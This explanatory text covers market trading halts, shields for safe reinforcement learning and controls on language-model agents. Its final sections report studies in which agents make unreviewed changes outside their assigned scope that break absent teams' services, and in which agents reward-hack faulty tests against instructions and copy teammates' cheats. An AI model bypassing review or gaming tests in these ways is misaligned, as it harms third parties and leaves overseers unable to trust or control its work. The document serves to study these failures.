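Share prices emerge from the decisions of many buyers and sellers. Exchanges need prices to move, but they also want to prevent sudden collapses, so they monitor prices and halt trading when a limit is reached. US exchanges introduced halts for the whole market in 1988, after the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies had fallen 22.6% in a day. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by the exchanges, the brokers' self-regulator and advisers from six financial firms, describes how the limits changed:

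| Introduced | Falls that halt trading |
|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 and 400 points, then about 12% and 19% |
| 1997 | 350 and 550 points, then about 5.4% and 8.5% |
| 1998 | 10%, 20% and 30% |
| 2012 | 7%, 13% and 20% |

The early limits were set in points, so they became tighter as share prices rose. In October 1997 a fall of only 4.5% halted the market. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, later noted that the index had fallen that far on 11 other days since 1945, and found little sign that the market had needed a halt. The exchanges responded by raising the limits.

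The new limits then proved too high. On 6 May 2010 the index dropped by about 9% and recovered within minutes, without reaching the 10% limit. Even a 10% fall would not have halted trading, because the crash came after 2:30 p.m., when that limit no longer applied. *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (Moise and Flaherty of the SEC, 2017) reports that over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices that differed by at least 60% from those a few minutes earlier. Some shares sold for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

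The drone swarm needed a monitor for the whole group because the total could be too high even when each vehicle complied. The crash showed the opposite problem, since a moderate fall in the index hid extreme falls in individual shares. According to its *Investor Bulletin*, the SEC approved halts for single stocks in June 2010 and, in May 2012, a plan to replace them with price bands. The exchanges also lowered the limits for the whole market, extended them until 3:25 p.m. and based them on the S&P 500, an index of 500 companies.

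A price band is a behavioural envelope that limits trades in a share to a range around its recent price. This reference price is normally the average over the previous five minutes, but it updates only when the average has moved by at least 1%. If the reference price is $100 and the band is 5%, trades can take place only between $95 and $105. If the lowest asking price drops to $95 and every buyer offers less, the market has 15 seconds to recover, for example because buyers take the shares on offer at $95. If it does not recover, the exchange pauses trading in the share for five minutes and reopens it with an auction.

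The 15 seconds are meant to separate a momentary shortage of buyers from a lasting change in value. Moise and Flaherty found that most shares that reached a band recovered within that time. After a pause, prices tended to return to the range that applied before it, which suggests that many pauses also came from temporary shortages. Such pauses may still be useful if they prevent trades at absurd prices, but the number of cancelled trades, Moise and Flaherty's rough measure of such errors, was no lower than under the earlier single-stock halts. Pauses became rarer for large, heavily traded shares and more frequent for the others.

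Many separate halts can combine into a larger disruption. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that extreme price movements set off 1,278 halts on 24 August 2015, when the market opened sharply lower. An estimate in Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* attributes about 85% of the day's halts to exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares but trade like a single share. Safeguards against sudden collapses kept nearly half of the shares that the funds held from trading at the New York Stock Exchange's opening. Without current prices for those shares, traders could not easily tell what the funds were worth, and the funds' prices plunged.

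The safeguards on the shares thus contributed to the halts in the funds, as collision filters can cause a deadlock among robots. They were probably not the only cause, since Gerig and Murphy found in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* that the pauses followed a surge in trading and the withdrawal of traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell.

The exchanges later revised the price-band rules. One known cause of unnecessary pauses was an unrealistic reference price at the start of the day, before a share had traded. Xiong (2024) found that an amendment in force since July 2016 had greatly reduced the number of unnecessary pauses.

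The limits for the whole market were first seriously tested in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. The S&P 500 fell by 7% on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, and each fall halted trading for 15 minutes. On 16 March the halt came one second after the official opening, before most of the index's shares had been through their opening auctions. All the shares in the index were trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, but on all four days the index fell further after trading resumed. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. However, the group was assessing its own members' rules, and nobody can know how quickly prices would have steadied without a halt.

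The exchange for futures (contracts to buy or sell at a later date) had to manually halt trading in related contracts. This took about a minute each time, during which traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts. Futures now resume trading five minutes before shares do, so share traders have a recent price to refer to.

### Whether halts attract prices to the limit

People can react to a monitor as well as to the market. Traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it begins, which can push the price to the limit that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

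The strongest case for the magnet effect comes from China, which introduced trading halts in January 2016 at index movements of 5% and 7%, the second of which closed the market for the rest of the day. The index reached both limits twice within four trading days, and the authorities suspended the rule. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers* reports evidence of the effect in those events. The two limits were close together, so after the first halt traders had reason to fear that they would soon be unable to sell. The US limits of 1997 had the same weakness and, according to the working group's report, may have added to the selling after the first halt.

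Studies of shorter halts have mostly found the opposite. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) examined 3,271 brief interruptions on two European exchanges and found that trading slowed as prices approached the limit. The exchanges' trade body, WFE, found that US traders also held back just before the halts of March 2020. But *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Dong, Chen and colleagues) examined nine halts in six countries that month and found that prices moved faster as they neared the limit, although trading volume fell in most cases.

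These results are compatible, because prices can fall quickly on little trading if buyers withdraw. Faster movement is also weak evidence of a magnet effect, since a study of falls that reached the limit leaves out those that slowed and stopped short. On 11 March 2020, for instance, the S&P 500 fell by 6.07%, short of the first limit. Five days later it resumed falling after the first halt and reached 12.18%, short of the second limit of 13%. The evidence therefore gives little reason to fear a magnet effect from brief, widely spaced halts. The MWCB Working Group drew no conclusion about the 20% limit, which closes the market for the day, because it had no data on falls of that size.

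## Blocking unsafe actions in reinforcement learning with shields

An agent that learns by trial and error may try actions that cause harm. A runtime monitor reports a violation only once the evidence is complete, which may be too late to prevent that harm. A shield removes unsafe actions from the agent's choices, both during and after training. The agent can still learn any behaviour that uses the remaining actions, including behaviour nobody foresaw.

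*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) brought shields into reinforcement learning. Its method computes the shield automatically from a safety requirement and a model of the agent's environment. Like run-time assurance, the method does not depend on how the learning algorithm works.

### Building a shield step by step

Suppose a robot moves on a grid of six squares. The two amber squares are in front of a fire exit, and one of them is wet:

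| A | B (amber) | C |
|---|---|---|
| D | E (amber, wet) | F |

At each step the robot moves to a neighbouring square or stays where it is. When it tries to leave E, its wheels may slip, and then it stays there. The robot must never spend two steps in a row in the amber zone. Engineers can build a shield for this requirement as follows:

1. They write the requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about events over time. Here it is G(amber → X ¬amber), where G means "always", X means "at the next step" and ¬ means "not".
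2. They turn the requirement into an automaton, a simple machine that reads events one at a time and recognises every violation. Its state is "clear" while the robot is outside the zone and "crossing" when the robot has just entered. If the next square is amber too, the state becomes "violated" and stays that way.
3. They combine the automaton with a model of the environment. Each state of this combination, the product, is a pair such as (B, crossing). There are 6 × 3 = 18 pairs, but only six can occur before a violation: "clear" with A, C, D or F, and "crossing" with B or E.
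4. They find the winning states, from which the robot can avoid a violation for ever. Starting with the six pairs, they repeatedly delete any pair in which every action might lead to a violation or to a deleted pair. They delete (E, crossing), because staying or moving up to B violates the requirement at once, and a move left or right may fail. The other five pairs each have at least one safe action, so the deletions stop there.
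5. They permit an action only if all its possible results are winning states.

This gives the following shield:

| Square | Permitted | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| A | Stay, right, down | None |
| B | Left, right | Stay, down |
| C | Stay, left, down | None |
| D | Stay, up | Right |
| F | Stay, up | Left |

The shield blocks every move into E. A robot that has just entered E has not violated anything yet, but it may be unable to leave in time. The robot can still get from D to F through A, B and C, in four moves instead of two.

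The shield permits 12 of the 16 actions in these five squares and leaves the choice among them to the learning agent. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) explain in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* that a case like this always has one most permissive shield. That shield is sound and permits every action that any sound shield would permit, so a designer never has to give up one safe action to keep another.

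*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) explains that engineers can apply a shield before or after the agent chooses an action. A shield applied before the choice offers the agent only permitted actions, while one applied afterwards replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. Replacement works with any learning algorithm, but it may bias the learning because the agent sees the results of an action it did not choose. Still, shielding improved learning performance in most of the experiments by Alshiekh and colleagues.

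### Probabilistic shields and the violation budget

A strict shield blocks any action that might lead to a violation, however unlikely. If B were wet too, the shield would keep the robot on its own side of the grid forever, even if its wheels slipped only once in a million attempts.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) addressed this with shields that keep the probability of a violation low instead of ruling violations out. It models the environment as a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action.

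In the version Pranger and Könighofer use, an action's risk is the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. The shield permits actions whose risk is at or below a threshold. If no action qualifies, it permits the least risky one. Suppose the robot's wheels slip in 10% of its attempts to leave E. Entering E then has a risk of 0.1, so a shield with a threshold of 0.05 blocks it and one with a threshold of 0.2 permits it.

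Pranger and Könighofer tested such shields on a grid where the agent had a 10% chance of slipping on some tiles and could fall into lava. Agents trained with shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 earned high rewards early and rarely fell in. An unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

A threshold for each action does not limit the total risk. If the threshold is 0.2 and the robot crosses E ten times, the probability of at least one violation is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, limit the total with a violation budget, which is the probability of a violation that the agent may still incur. The shield keeps track of the budget and applies two rules:

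- The budget in each possible next state must be at least the lowest risk achievable from there. A violation counts as a budget of 1.
- The average budget over the possible next states must not exceed the current budget.

Suppose the robot starts at D with a budget of 0.15. It may enter E, where the lowest achievable risk is 0.1. When it then tries to move on to F, there is a 10% chance of a violation and a 90% chance of reaching F with some remaining budget v:

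0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × v ≤ 0.15, so v ≤ 0.056

This is less than the 0.1 that the robot needs to enter E again, so it must normally return by the dry route. It may also choose at random, entering E with a probability of 56% and otherwise staying at F. The average risk is then 0.56 × 0.1 = 0.056, which is within the budget. The shield therefore restricts the agent's action probabilities, and the agent can use its whole budget.

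### Shields for unknown probabilities

Engineers seldom know the exact probabilities and have to estimate them. Suppose the robot's wheels slipped once in 20 trials. A shield that treated this 5% estimate as exact would let a robot with a budget of 0.15 cross E three times, because 1 − 0.95³ is about 14%. If the true rate were 10%, three crossings would have a 27% risk of a violation.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead calculate a range that contains the true probability with high confidence, and build the shield for the worst case within that range. With one slip in 20 trials, the 95% range is about 0.1% to 25%. The worst case exceeds the budget, so the robot may choose the wet route with a probability of at most about 60%. With 100 slips in 2,000 trials, the range narrows to about 4% to 6%, and the robot may cross twice. The full method needs somewhat wider ranges, because all the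 ranges in the model must be correct at the same time.

Their main result is that this shield is both sound and optimal for the model with ranges. Every policy it admits is safe, meaning that the probability of a violation stays within the budget even in the worst case. The shield also admits every safe policy. In the formal theorem, optimality means that for any safe policy, the shield admits one that earns at least as much reward. If the engineers only have an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk, the admitted policy may earn slightly less.

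Of all the safeguards for a learning agent, this shield most closely matches, in formal terms, the goal of permitting good emergent behaviour while excluding the bad. It excludes only policies that exceed the permitted risk, whereas a fixed safety margin also excludes some harmless behaviour. Its test depends on the effects of behaviour, so an unfamiliar strategy is as acceptable as a familiar one.

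The result depends on several assumptions:

- The designers can express the harm as a safety property. The shield also admits policies that cause harms nobody listed, as well as policies that achieve nothing.
- The situations that matter for safety are finite in number. If the model simplifies the environment, each sequence of simplified states and actions must correspond to only one real history. Soundness does not need this second condition, but optimality does.
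- The true probabilities lie within the estimated ranges. The experiments used an overall confidence of 95%.
- The designers know which outcomes are possible, or know a minimum probability for any outcome that can occur. Otherwise, no number of trials can prove that an unobserved outcome is impossible.

The shield is optimal only for the worst case within the ranges, so it may keep blocking a policy that is safe in the real environment until more data narrow those ranges.

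Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shields on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a gridworld with bombs and the game Pacman. They took between 10 and 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action. With the fewest samples, the ranges were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the safety requirement. Wherever they could build a robust shield, the agents met the required probability of safety. As the number of samples increased, these agents' rewards approached those of agents whose shields used the true probabilities. Agents with shields based on simple estimates often earned high rewards, but they frequently missed the safety requirement when the number of samples was small or moderate. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes and three random seeds, so the case for safety depends mainly on the proof.

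### Shields that keep the goal within reach

A robot that stays in square A forever satisfies its shield but never reaches F. This robot has a route to F and only needs an incentive to take it. In other cases, the permitted actions can lead the learning agent into a part of the environment where it can no longer reach its goal, or the shield can block every route from the start.

*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) presents shields that keep the agent's goals achievable. The specifications define what the system guarantees if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, and these guarantees may include liveness properties. The shield blocks an action if it would break a safety rule or lead to a state from which the agent could no longer be sure of meeting its goals. It does not force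 the agent to pursue those goals.

One example is a pump in a mine. The pump must run after the water gets high, to prevent flooding, and must be off after methane appears, to prevent an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two guarantees conflict and the shield has no correct action to permit.

Their system detects the broken assumption and pauses the agent. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they fit what has happened, and a second program checks whether the guarantees are still achievable. If not, the learning program weakens the guarantees as well, and the system builds a new shield. In the mine, the repaired guarantee requires pumping only when there is no methane.

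Georgescu and colleagues also wanted the pump always to clear high water eventually. The original assumptions made this impossible because methane could remain for ever and keep the pump off, so they had to assume that periods of at least two steps without methane keep recurring. Checking whether the requirement was achievable exposed a condition that a designer might easily have overlooked.

They trained agents under the original assumption and tested them in a mine that violated it. The rewards are negative, so a figure closer to zero is better:

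| Controller in the changed mine | Average reward | Met the repaired guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller for the original specification | −821 | 0% |
| Fixed controller for the repaired specification | −1,018 | 100% |
| Learning agent without a shield | −672 | 0% |
| Learning agent with the original shield | −747 | 0% |
| Learning agent with the repairing shield | −765 | 100% |

The agent with the repairing shield earned far more reward than the fixed controller that also met the guarantees. This is good evidence for restricting a learning agent instead of replacing it with a fully specified controller.

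In a second test, based on the submarine game Seaquest, the oxygen began to run out twice as fast as the specification assumed. The repair kept the rule that the submarine must never run out of oxygen, and dropped a requirement to reach divers only when the submarine could no longer fulfil it. The agent met the repaired guarantees every time and scored 58.8 on average. Two methods that discourage violations during training without blocking actions also kept the submarine safe, but scored only 20 and 22.5.

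The repairs are readable, but the system makes them without human approval. In the mine, it in effect treated flooding as more acceptable than an explosion. That seems right, but an assurer would probably want people to decide in advance which guarantees the system may weaken.

Another approach enforces goals that have deadlines. Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, use control barrier functions to make a learning robot visit moving targets on time, such as a charging station on a vehicle. The function measures how much time the robot can spare:

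spare time = time left − (distance + target's top speed × time left) ÷ (robot's top speed − strongest disturbance)

Suppose the charger is 30 metres away and can move at 1 m/s, the robot can move at 4 m/s, and wind can slow it by 1 m/s. With 20 seconds left, the robot has 20 − (30 + 20) ÷ 3, or about 3.3 seconds, to spare. It can explore freely until this margin reaches zero, then must head for the charger. The method assumes that the robot can immediately move in any direction and that the designers know all the speed limits. Yüksel and colleagues demonstrated it only in simulation.

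### Two robots and a one-lane bridge

Shielding several agents is harder because the safety of one agent's action can depend on what another does at the same moment. Suppose two robots stand at opposite ends of a bridge with a single lane, and crossing takes one step:

| Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | Waits | Safe |
| Goes | Waits | Safe |
| Waits | Goes | Safe |
| Goes | Goes | Collision |

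A central shield that controls both robots can permit all three safe joint actions, but sound independent local shields must forbid at least one of them. Each local shield permits a set of actions for its own robot, and the robots may choose any combination of permitted actions. To allow both the joint action in which only robot 1 goes and the one in which only robot 2 goes, each robot's own shield must permit it to go. Both robots may then go at once, which is unsafe.

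They can keep at most two safe joint actions, by making one robot wait and leaving the other free. A more cautious rule permits an action only if it is safe whatever the other robot does. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) point out in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that this leaves only the joint action in which both robots wait, so neither ever crosses. A rule that permits any action that is safe for at least one action by the other robot is too permissive, because it lets both robots go at once.

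The restriction applies to each step separately. If the robots share a clock, the shields can let robot 1 go at even steps and robot 2 at odd steps. Each robot can then cross within two steps, but the shields still block one safe joint action at each step.

### Letting agents rely on one another

A local shield can allow more actions if its designers know what the other agents' shields guarantee. Brorholt and colleagues use this in compositional shields, where the agents are ordered and each can rely on the guarantees of those before it.

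The main example is a line of ten cars, in which the front car behaves randomly and a learning agent drives each of the others. Every gap must stay above 0 and below 200 metres. No local shield can guarantee this for a car in the middle, because the car behind might hit it, and a damaged car stops and can no longer control its distance from the car ahead. The guarantees are therefore built up from the back of the line. The last car's shield guarantees that it never hits the car ahead, that car's shield can rely on this guarantee, and the same step is repeated for each learning car further forward.

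The local shields were also much faster to compute. After 12 hours, a central shield for only three cars was less than 3% complete, and Brorholt and colleagues stopped computing it. When they reduced the maximum gap to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes and the local version took 3 seconds. With the full 200-metre maximum, one local shield took 6.5 seconds, and they could reuse it for all nine controlled cars.

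In this test, the shielded agents had no safety violations and an average score of 26,435, where a lower score means smaller gaps between the cars. The best policy from a standard method without shields scored better, at 16,854, but its cars drove very close together and sometimes crashed. In a second test, with ten linked units of a chemical plant, the shielded agents scored better than the unshielded ones, at 172 compared with 291.

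Designers have to find suitable guarantees by hand, which Brorholt and colleagues call an art. Their method also does not allow two agents to rely on each other, because circular reasoning of that kind can be unsound. Adalat and colleagues do allow it, by checking all the guarantees together as one contract. A contract gives each agent an obligation, and a program certifies it if two conditions hold:

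- The obligations together imply the global safety requirement.
- From the starting state, each agent always has at least one permitted action, and every combination of permitted actions keeps all the obligations satisfied.

The second condition justifies the mutual reliance, because the program has already checked every combination that the shields allow. Altmann and colleagues' framework similarly requires that the local specifications together imply the global one.

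On the bridge, a contract that makes robot 2 wait lets robot 1 go. It still permits only two of the three safe joint actions, but the designers can certify several contracts and use a selection program to try them during training and find which one earns the agents the most reward. The program switches contracts only between episodes, so the agents remain safe throughout. The best safe policy remains available if at least one certified contract permits it.

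Adalat and colleagues tested this on six tasks. Three of them had no independent local shields that could guarantee the chosen requirement:

| Task | Forbidden outcome | Independent shields exist | Contracts checked | Contracts certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars in a line | An unsafe gap | Yes | 12,001 | 22 |
| Trains on a single track | A deadlocked train | Yes | 4,097 | 337 |
| Foraging | A failed attempt to lift food | Yes | 4,097 | 390 |
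| Warehouse | An empty robot blocks one carrying a requested shelf | No | 1,369 | 16 |
| Route planning | An agent obstructs another's reserved route | No | 4,097 | 81 |
| Doors and plates | The runner loses its way back | No | 2 | 1 |

In the last task, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a runner crosses to the goal. Without a contract, the runner's shield must guard against a holder stepping off at any moment, so the researchers had to keep the runner out of the doorways. The contract requires the holders to stay until the runner reaches the goal. In tasks where independent shields were possible, contracts increased the reward and brought it closer to that of centrally controlled agents. The tasks were small, with only two or three learning agents.

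### Agents that see only part of the scene

A local shield also needs enough information to determine which actions are safe. In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026), the agents cannot communicate and see only nearby squares. Each shield records what its agent has observed and keeps a list of the situations the whole group might be in. It permits only actions that are safe in every situation on the list.

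Yang and Yoshida tested two such shields on small grids. The cautious one often forces agents to stay where they are, while the permissive one allows as much movement as their method can show to be safe. On a 4 by 4 grid with nine obstacles, agents that chose at random from the permitted actions had these results:

| Agents | How far they see | Shield | Runs with a collision | Runs where the shield had no safe action to offer | Runs where all agents reached their targets |
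|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Any distance | None | 72.7% | 0% | 27.3% |
| 2 | 2 squares | Cautious | 0% | 0% | 5.1% |
| 2 | 2 squares | Permissive | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| 2 | 1 square | Permissive | 0% | 0% | 90.6% |
| 2 | Own square only | Permissive | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3 | 2 squares | Permissive | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |
| 3 | 1 square | Permissive | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |

Both shields prevented all collisions, so an assurer could not distinguish them by collision rate alone. But the permissive shield let two agents that could see two squares finish 18 times as often as the other shield did. When the agents saw less, the permissive shield more often ran out of actions that it could guarantee to be safe. As with fallback controllers, better sensors therefore let a shield permit more of the agents' useful behaviour.

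### Models, state spaces and tools

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, describes shielding as a method that ensures provable safety, but as in model checking, the proof applies only to the model. If the engineers had not known that square E was wet, their shield would have let the robot enter it. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for an approximate model the main downside of their approach. They argue that a model is unavoidable when the safe actions depend on the state of the environment, because without one there is no way to know which actions are safe.

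The model must also be small enough to compute with, because state explosion affects shields as well as model checking. Engineers can reduce the number of states by leaving out details that do not affect the safety requirement, but they have to be sure that those details are irrelevant.

For models with continuous quantities such as speed and distance, engineers can use a mathematical proof instead of a list of states. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) describes shields based on such proofs, which permit only actions that are provably safe in the model. The tool ModelPlex can automatically turn such a model into a program that checks each action.

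Pranger and Könighofer's TempestPy connects an existing program for computing shields to the standard software for reinforcement learning, so adding a shield to a training run now takes only a few lines of code. It still examines every state individually, which restricts it to small state spaces. TempestPy automatically generates models for the gridworlds it comes with. For other environments, engineers have to write the model in the language of the model checker PRISM, along with a function that translates the agent's observations into states of the model. A mistake in that function could cause the shield to check the wrong state and permit a harmful action.

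## Keeping useful cooperation among language-model agents and stopping the harmful kind

Engineers can compute a shield for a small grid, but an office or a large software project has far too many states for that. Companies still use AI agents there. These agents run on language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text, and can edit files, run programs and send messages. Companies control them mainly through written instructions, access permissions and reviewers. Agents that help one another can finish work that would otherwise stall, but in doing so they can also bypass these controls.

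### Favours that bypass review

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) studies pairs of agents that have separate tasks in the same software project. One agent, the requester, may need a change to a settings file that belongs to the other, the owner. The requester cannot edit the file and has to ask a reviewer, which approves only changes that harm nobody else. If the reviewer is unavailable, the requester cannot proceed, but the owner can still make the change. The owner has permission to edit its own file, so it meets its local specification. But the change skips review and may break a service that belongs to an absent team, which violates the global specification.

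An agent's scope is the set of files and other resources that its task requires it to change. Let T*ᵣ* be the requester's scope, T*ₒ* the owner's scope, and W the set of resources that the owner changes without review. The change is a favour if

W ∩ (T*ᵣ* − T*ₒ*) ≠ ∅

When an owner does a favour, it changes something that the requester's task needs and its own task does not. A favour is harmful if it lowers the score of anyone other than the requester. In the experiments, a favour counts as harmful if it makes an absent team's tests fail and undoing it makes them pass again.

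Suppose the requester's service has to fetch 1,000 items at a time, but a shared setting limits every service to 100. Whether the owner can help safely depends on the other services:

| Case | Possible favours | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | All are safe | No other service uses the setting |
| Avoidable | Some are safe and some are harmful | Other services need the limit of 100, but the owner can add a separate limit for the requester |
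| Conflicting | All are harmful | Other services need the limit of 100, and the software allows only one limit |

The conflicting example is invented, while the other two follow tasks that Choudhury and colleagues used.

### How often the favours cause harm

Choudhury and colleagues built a test called FavorBench from ten small software projects they created for it. Each run has 12 tasks, and the reviewer is available only for the first two, which are a warm-up. Five of the remaining ten are traps, in which the obvious change breaks an absent team's service but a safe alternative also completes the task. In the other five, no absent team depends on the resource. Agents earn points only for their own tasks and keep the same roles throughout a run, so an owner cannot expect a favour in return.

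Across 400 runs with four models, owners did at least one favour in 58.8% of runs. On the trap tasks, 43.7% of favours harmed an absent team, although a safe alternative always existed. The models differed widely, and so did the results after two kinds of warm-up:

| Model | Tasks with a favour, safe warm-up | Tasks with a favour, trap warm-up | Harmful favours on traps, safe warm-up | Harmful favours on traps, trap warm-up |
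|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 70.2% | 67.2% | 49.7% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.4% | 41.8% | 70.3% | 52.3% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 43.2% | 34.0% | 75.2% | 42.5% |
| Claude-Sonnet-5.5 | 29.0% | 29.2% | 0% | 1.4% |

In the trap warm-up, the agents could see the reviewer reject harmful changes. The share of harmful favours was then 18 to 33 percentage points lower for every model except Claude, so a few examples of the reviewer's judgement may have helped the agents choose safer changes.

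The favours were useful. The requesters' tasks were nearly impossible without one, so requesters completed almost exactly as many tasks as owners did favours. The harm was hard to notice because the tests the agents could run still passed after a harmful change. Even so, Claude's agents chose safe changes almost every time. They helped less often than the others, but their results show that an agent can help without causing this kind of harm.

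Owners often helped without being asked. In about half of the favours, the requester had written only to the reviewer, and the owner saw the message in a shared channel and made the change itself. Owners explicitly refused in only 1.4% of tasks. But they helped less when they had fewer turns per task. Owners running on GPT did favours in 86% of tasks with 15 turns, 43% with eight and none with four. An assurer who tested agents only under tight turn limits could therefore miss the behaviour.

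Choudhury and colleagues also adapted CooperBench, a test that uses real open-source projects, and found at least one favour in 95% of the runs for each of the four models. This version had no absent teams, so it couldn't measure how often favours do damage.

### Restricting the help

Choudhury and colleagues tried their remedies on GPT only. Some of them restrict how agents communicate or what they may change:

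| Remedy | Tasks with a favour | Harmful favours on traps | Requester's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 44.7% | 86% |
| Agents must send requests only to the reviewer | 61% | 44.4% | 61% |
| Agents have no shared channel | 20% | 33.3% | 20% |
| Agents may change only what their own tasks need | 0% | No favours | 0% |

Telling agents to send requests only to the reviewer stopped direct requests, but owners still read the messages and volunteered. The own-task rule works better because it applies to the agent that makes the change. It excludes all harm if changes within an agent's own scope and changes approved by the reviewer are always harmless. However, by definition it excludes every favour, including safe ones, so no requester finished a task while the reviewer was away. In the experiment the rule was only an instruction, though the agents followed it in every task.

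Agents may keep to their own work even without such a rule. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of up to 80 agents building a computer game together. Agents on two older models edited the same files but left many conflicting changes unfinished. Agents on two newer models avoided most conflicts, but only because each worked almost entirely on its own files. Agents on Claude Sonnet 5 shared files and completed most of their changes. An assurer who counted only conflicts would see little difference between agents that cooperate well and agents that barely cooperate.

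The best result came from keeping the reviewer available. In a separate comparison of 100 tasks per condition, requesters completed 93% with a permanent reviewer and 54% when the reviewer left after the warm-up. The permanent reviewer also eliminated favours, because requesters no longer needed them. But this reviewer was a program that the researchers had designed to approve only harmless changes, whereas human reviewers are slower and make mistakes.

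### Making the help safer

Other remedies leave agents free to help but discourage harmful changes. Choudhury and colleagues tested them on 200 trap tasks per condition. With a harm penalty, both agents lost 10 points for each of the absent teams' tests that failed. With feedback, automatic tests reported after each task which services had broken and which files were responsible. A more precise version also named the exact change that had caused the failure. Their percentages correspond to these numbers of favours:

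| Remedy | Safe favours | Harmful favours | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | 68 | 43.9% |
| Harm penalty | 107 | 34 | 24.1% |
| Feedback naming the files | 123 | 42 | 25.5% |
| Feedback naming the exact change | 138 | 36 | 20.7% |

Agents did almost the same number of harmful favours with the penalty as with the precise feedback, but they did 31 more safe ones with the feedback. Favours fell from 77.5% of tasks to 70.5% with the penalty and rose to 87% with the precise feedback. The penalty sometimes deterred harmless help. In one task, the owner safely arranged for a single service to keep its logs for a year when there was no penalty. With the penalty, the owner agreed to the same proposal but left the change to the absent reviewer.

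The comparison does not isolate the effect of losing points, because agents in the penalty condition also learned how many tests had failed. Still, it suggests that agents need information about which changes cause harm as well as a reason to avoid it. Feedback also arrives only after something has broken. Even with the precise version, about one favour in five was harmful, which would be far too many for a payment system or a hospital. Every trap had a safe alternative, but a conflicting case has none, so even with better information the owner has to refuse or wait for a reviewer.

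### The guarded rule

A third approach is to check each favour before the owner makes it. Under what Choudhury and colleagues call the guarded rule, an agent may make a change if

W ⊆ T*ₒ*, or the check certifies the change as safe

An agent can therefore work freely within its own scope but needs a certificate to help outside it. The check is sound if it certifies only changes that leave nobody other than the beneficiary worse off. In the earlier example, a sound check would not certify raising the shared limit to 1,000 but could certify a separate limit for the requester.

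The proof that this rule prevents harm assumes that changes approved by the reviewer and changes within an agent's own scope are harmless. Every other permitted change has a certificate, and a sound check never certifies a harmful change. The rule would also allow safe favours that the own-task rule forbids.

Choudhury and colleagues present the guarded rule as an ideal and did not test it. Nobody has shown that a sound check is possible for a realistic project, where the developers may not know every affected team or have tests for everything those teams need. Soundness alone also doesn't make the rule useful, because a check that never certifies anything is sound but turns the guarded rule back into the own-task rule. If two owners obtain certificates at the same time, their changes may each be safe alone but harmful together, like two robots entering a one-lane bridge from opposite ends.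 The system would have to check the second change again after making the first.

### Copying cheats and copying cooperation

Agents that read one another's work can copy bad solutions as well as good ones. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems, each with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade code that merely satisfied a test, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents that wrote such code to pass the faulty test counted as cheating.

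Most of the experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna. Only 7% of its agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's code, 94% cheated after the record showed a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", compared with 4% when it showed only honest work. Some teams produced the first cheat themselves, largely because they were told that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When Vaid told agents working alone the same thing, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not told this.

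Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw the cheats in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and leaves open whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would help.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network always cheated. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. But on the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depends on the task as well as on the connections between agents.

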